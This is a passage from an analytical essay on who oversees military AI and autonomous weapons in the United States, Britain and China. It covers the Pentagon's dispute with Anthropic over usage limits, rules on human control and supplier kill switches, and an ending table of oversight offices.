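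The planned Autonomous Warfare Command also puts speed first. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, which describes the command's mission as building and sustaining cheap unmanned forces quickly. The memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations, and the Pentagon is due to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The two people building the command report directly to Hegseth. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without legislation. The parts of the memo that Vincent reports do not mention an independent overseer, though the planners still have ten months before initial operations to add one.

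### Hegseth and Bradley on human control

Hegseth and Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, put very different emphasis on the human role. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports both positions. Hegseth has insisted that the Pentagon be free to use AI in any lawful way. In January he told SpaceX employees that he would reject models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In May Bradley told a special forces conference in Tampa that troops had to be "very careful" about how they brought AI into the use of lethal force.

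*AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'* (White and Schogol, 2026) reports a firmer promise from Bradley at the same event: "There will always be a human in the loop of that delivery of violence." He added that his command tests its AI tools before deploying them and does not let computers order or carry out lethal actions.

A person could agree with both Hegseth and Bradley, because Hegseth was mostly talking about what suppliers may forbid, while Bradley was talking about what a commander needs to know before he uses a weapon. Bradley's promise is less strict than it sounds. He compared AI to a stone thrown from a sling, whose thrower had to be confident that it would hit what he meant to hit. A thrown stone cannot be called back, so by that standard a human could be "in the loop" by launching an autonomous weapon that he trusted. According to AP, Bradley could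 imagine a future in which AI determines the targets.

Official statements leave the same question open. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But according to NDTV, the targeting doctrine approved two months earlier states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Both may be accurate, since that passage of the doctrine is about the future. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

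Bradley can make his own units go slower. Under Directive 3000.09, his command develops weapons much as the services do, and he has to submit new autonomous weapons for review, so his caution could keep a bad one from reaching the three officials. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told AP that people underestimate how careful the military is with new technology, because commanders want to avoid friendly fire and civilian deaths as well as win. But however careful Bradley is, he cannot act as a second authority over himself, and his successor may be less careful.

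### A supplier tries to set limits

In early 2026 Anthropic, a private company, tried to keep the power to refuse some military uses of its AI model Claude. It supplied Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks under a $200 million contract, but would not allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon adopted a policy in January requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two limits, and on 27 February the Pentagon rejected the limits.

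Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The company also feared surveillance that could track political dissent. A gap in American law gives these arguments some support. US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon writes and can waive the directive that governs them. Allowing "any lawful use" therefore lets the Pentagon set much of the limit on its own use of the model.

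The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Nobody elected Anthropic, and its managers could change their limits during a war. Soldiers might then find that a tool they depended on would not do what they had trained for. Hegseth wanted systems free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", and he and Trump accused the company of endangering national security. The worry about dependence is reasonable even for someone who agrees with both of Anthropic's limits. The national security accusation is much harder to justify, because a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another.

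The Pentagon bought from other companies, but it also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, ended the contract and barred other government contractors from working with the company. Anthropic sued, claiming that the label was illegal retaliation, since the designation exists to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. The suit was unresolved in late May, when AP reported that the Pentagon was emphasising its work with Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. In June, Bloomberg still described Anthropic as providing tools to classified networks, so its removal may have been gradual.

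Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a department can refuse to let a company write its rules and still adopt strict ones itself, although the Pentagon has yet to publish any new rules.

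Anthropic was more independent of the operational command than any official in the Pentagon, because no general could dismiss its managers or write their appraisals. But its consent covered whole categories of use, not individual attacks. It also lacked the bargaining power that had kept the dual key on the Thor missile in place, because the Pentagon had at least three other suppliers. If those suppliers had all insisted on Anthropic's limits, the outcome might have been different, at least until the government built its own models.

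NSPM-11 then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. No company may have the ability to block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reads this a little more broadly, as ending contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use. A company that only asks for a limit during negotiations might not meet the memorandum's standard for termination. Few companies are likely to test this after what happened to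 Anthropic.

The ban on remote switches has a safety benefit, because an overseer's own lock is of little use if a supplier can secretly change the model behind it. But the ban would also require a supplier to get government approval before disabling a swarm that a plotter had turned against the capital.

### Britain's responsible officers

British policy spreads responsibility for military AI among the organisations that use it. The Ministry of Defence set out the rules in November 2024 in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Each major defence organisation, such as the Army or the Royal Air Force, must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for whether its AI follows the ministry's ethical principles.

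Naming an officer avoids the confusion over responsibility that slowed the American civilian-harm programme. But these officers belong to the organisations they check. An Army officer who delayed a weapon that the head of the Army wanted would be obstructing his own superior. The job also covers how an organisation builds, buys and uses AI in general, and does not place a second person alongside a British captain who is about to launch a swarm.

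Military lawyers separately review each new British weapon, as the 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. They do not belong to the unit that will use the weapon, and they can examine it before anyone fires it. Like the American officials, they see a type of weapon and its test results but learn little about how a particular unit uses it a year later.

The rule these officers and lawyers apply may soon loosen. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

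Britain's published policy was already looser than that report implies. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a Ministry of Defence paper from June 2022, called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepted that this could mean supervising them in real time or setting their limits beforehand. The captain and inspector's agreement on area, time and number of attacks might meet that standard even if no one chose the individual guns. A change in 2026 might therefore affect what British forces do in practice more than what the written policy permits.

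The official's argument about adversaries is a good reason to allow faster weapons in some circumstances, such as defending a ship from missiles, but a poor one for weakening the checks before a mission. A jammed radio link or an enemy's faster drone does not prevent anyone from testing software the month before. If ministers relax the rule, the responsible officers will have to apply the new version, because they have no separate mandate from Parliament to keep the old one.

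### Which human decides in China

Chinese officials also promise human control. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Commentaries in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, have argued that AI should help commanders compare options while commanders still make the decisions.

At the United Nations in 2022, however, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly. The features it listed included having no human control during the whole attack and being impossible to stop once started. A weapon with a working off-switch might therefore be acceptable however it chose its targets. China's position also leaves open which human has to be in control. Major decisions in a Chinese unit formally belong to the party committee, so a promise that the commander will decide does not fit the army's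 own rules well. Such a promise may mean only that a person, rather than the machine, will decide.

Some American analysts expect the PLA's party committees to waste much of the time that AI saves. Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel who studies the PLA, argued in a 2024 paper for the Association of the United States Army that party control may be too rigid to allow the freedom that mission command gives subordinates. The US Army assessment that recommends slowing down party committees assumes much the same weakness.

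AI could make the problem worse by speeding up staff work but not committee approval. Suppose a Chinese brigade and its opponent each need six hours of staff work to prepare an attack. The Chinese brigade's party committee needs another hour to approve the plan, while the opposing commander approves his alone in ten minutes. The Chinese brigade takes seven hours in total, about 14 per cent longer than its opponent's six hours and ten minutes. If AI cuts both staffs' work to 30 minutes and approval times stay the same, the Chinese brigade takes 90 minutes, more than twice its opponent's 40.

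The PLA has ways around this. A commander can use the emergency exception, or the committee could agree limits on area, targets and time the day before and leave the rest to the commander, as the captain and the inspector did with the swarm. AI might also shorten the committee's meeting by preparing its papers. Wortzel's argument is therefore stronger for units that have to change their plans during a battle than for those carrying out a plan the committee has already approved.

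AI could also strengthen the party's hold over commanders. A commissar aboard a destroyer today has to notice that the captain has treated a risky approach as ordinary ship-handling. Command software could record what the captain saw, which options it offered him and how long he took to choose. The commissar and a party committee ashore could both read that record the next morning. This would make the commissar's reports more reliable without slowing the ship, and a captain who knew about the record might become more cautious even if nobody read it.

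The commissar himself might lose influence. If the committee ashore can use the data to monitor the captain, it has less need of a man aboard to report what happened, and it can check on the commissar too. Whoever maintains the software would also gain power, since an engineer who can edit the record can protect a friend or ruin a rival. These are only possibilities, and there is no good public evidence that Chinese political officers use AI records in this way.

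It is also unclear what political officers do in unmanned units. Under the PLA's general rule, a drone company should have a political instructor like any other company. Chinese-language military writing may well describe his duties, but no such text has turned up. It is unknown whether he has any say over the drones' software and target lists or only looks after the operators' morale and loyalty. If he only looks after the operators, he may supervise 20 of them closely and still have no control over the 500 drones they launch.

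The table lists the main offices in each country. "Outside" refers to the operational command of the unit that uses the weapon.

| Country | Office | Power | Reporting line | Outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Under secretaries and Vice Chairman who review autonomous weapons | Each can refuse a type of weapon, before development or before fielding | Secretary of Defense | Yes, but the lines meet at the Secretary |
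| United States | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Can waive that review for urgent military need | Secretary of Defense | Yes, but the lines meet at the Secretary |
| United States | Combatant commander | Decides how to use approved weapons | Secretary of Defense and President | No |
| United States | Legal adviser | Can object and contact the lawyer at the next headquarters | Commander and legal service | Partly |
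| United States | Congressional defence committees | Examine waivers, policy changes and yearly reports | Congress | Yes |
| United States | AI supplier | Can refuse to sell for some uses, but the government can replace it | Its own board | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Responsible AI Senior Officer | Answers for whether an organisation's AI follows the rules | The officer's own organisation | Partly |
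| United Kingdom | Lawyers who review new weapons | Examine whether a weapon is lawful | Ministry of Defence | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Defence ministers | Can tighten or relax the policy on human control | Prime Minister and Parliament | No, they direct the armed forces |
| China | Unit's party committee | Decides major issues, which can include attacks | Next higher party committee | No, it runs the unit |
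| China | Political officer | Helps to decide, signs orders and reports on the commander | Higher political officer or party committee; accounts differ | Partly |
| China | Commander | Carries out military decisions and can decide alone in an emergency | Higher commander and party committee | No |
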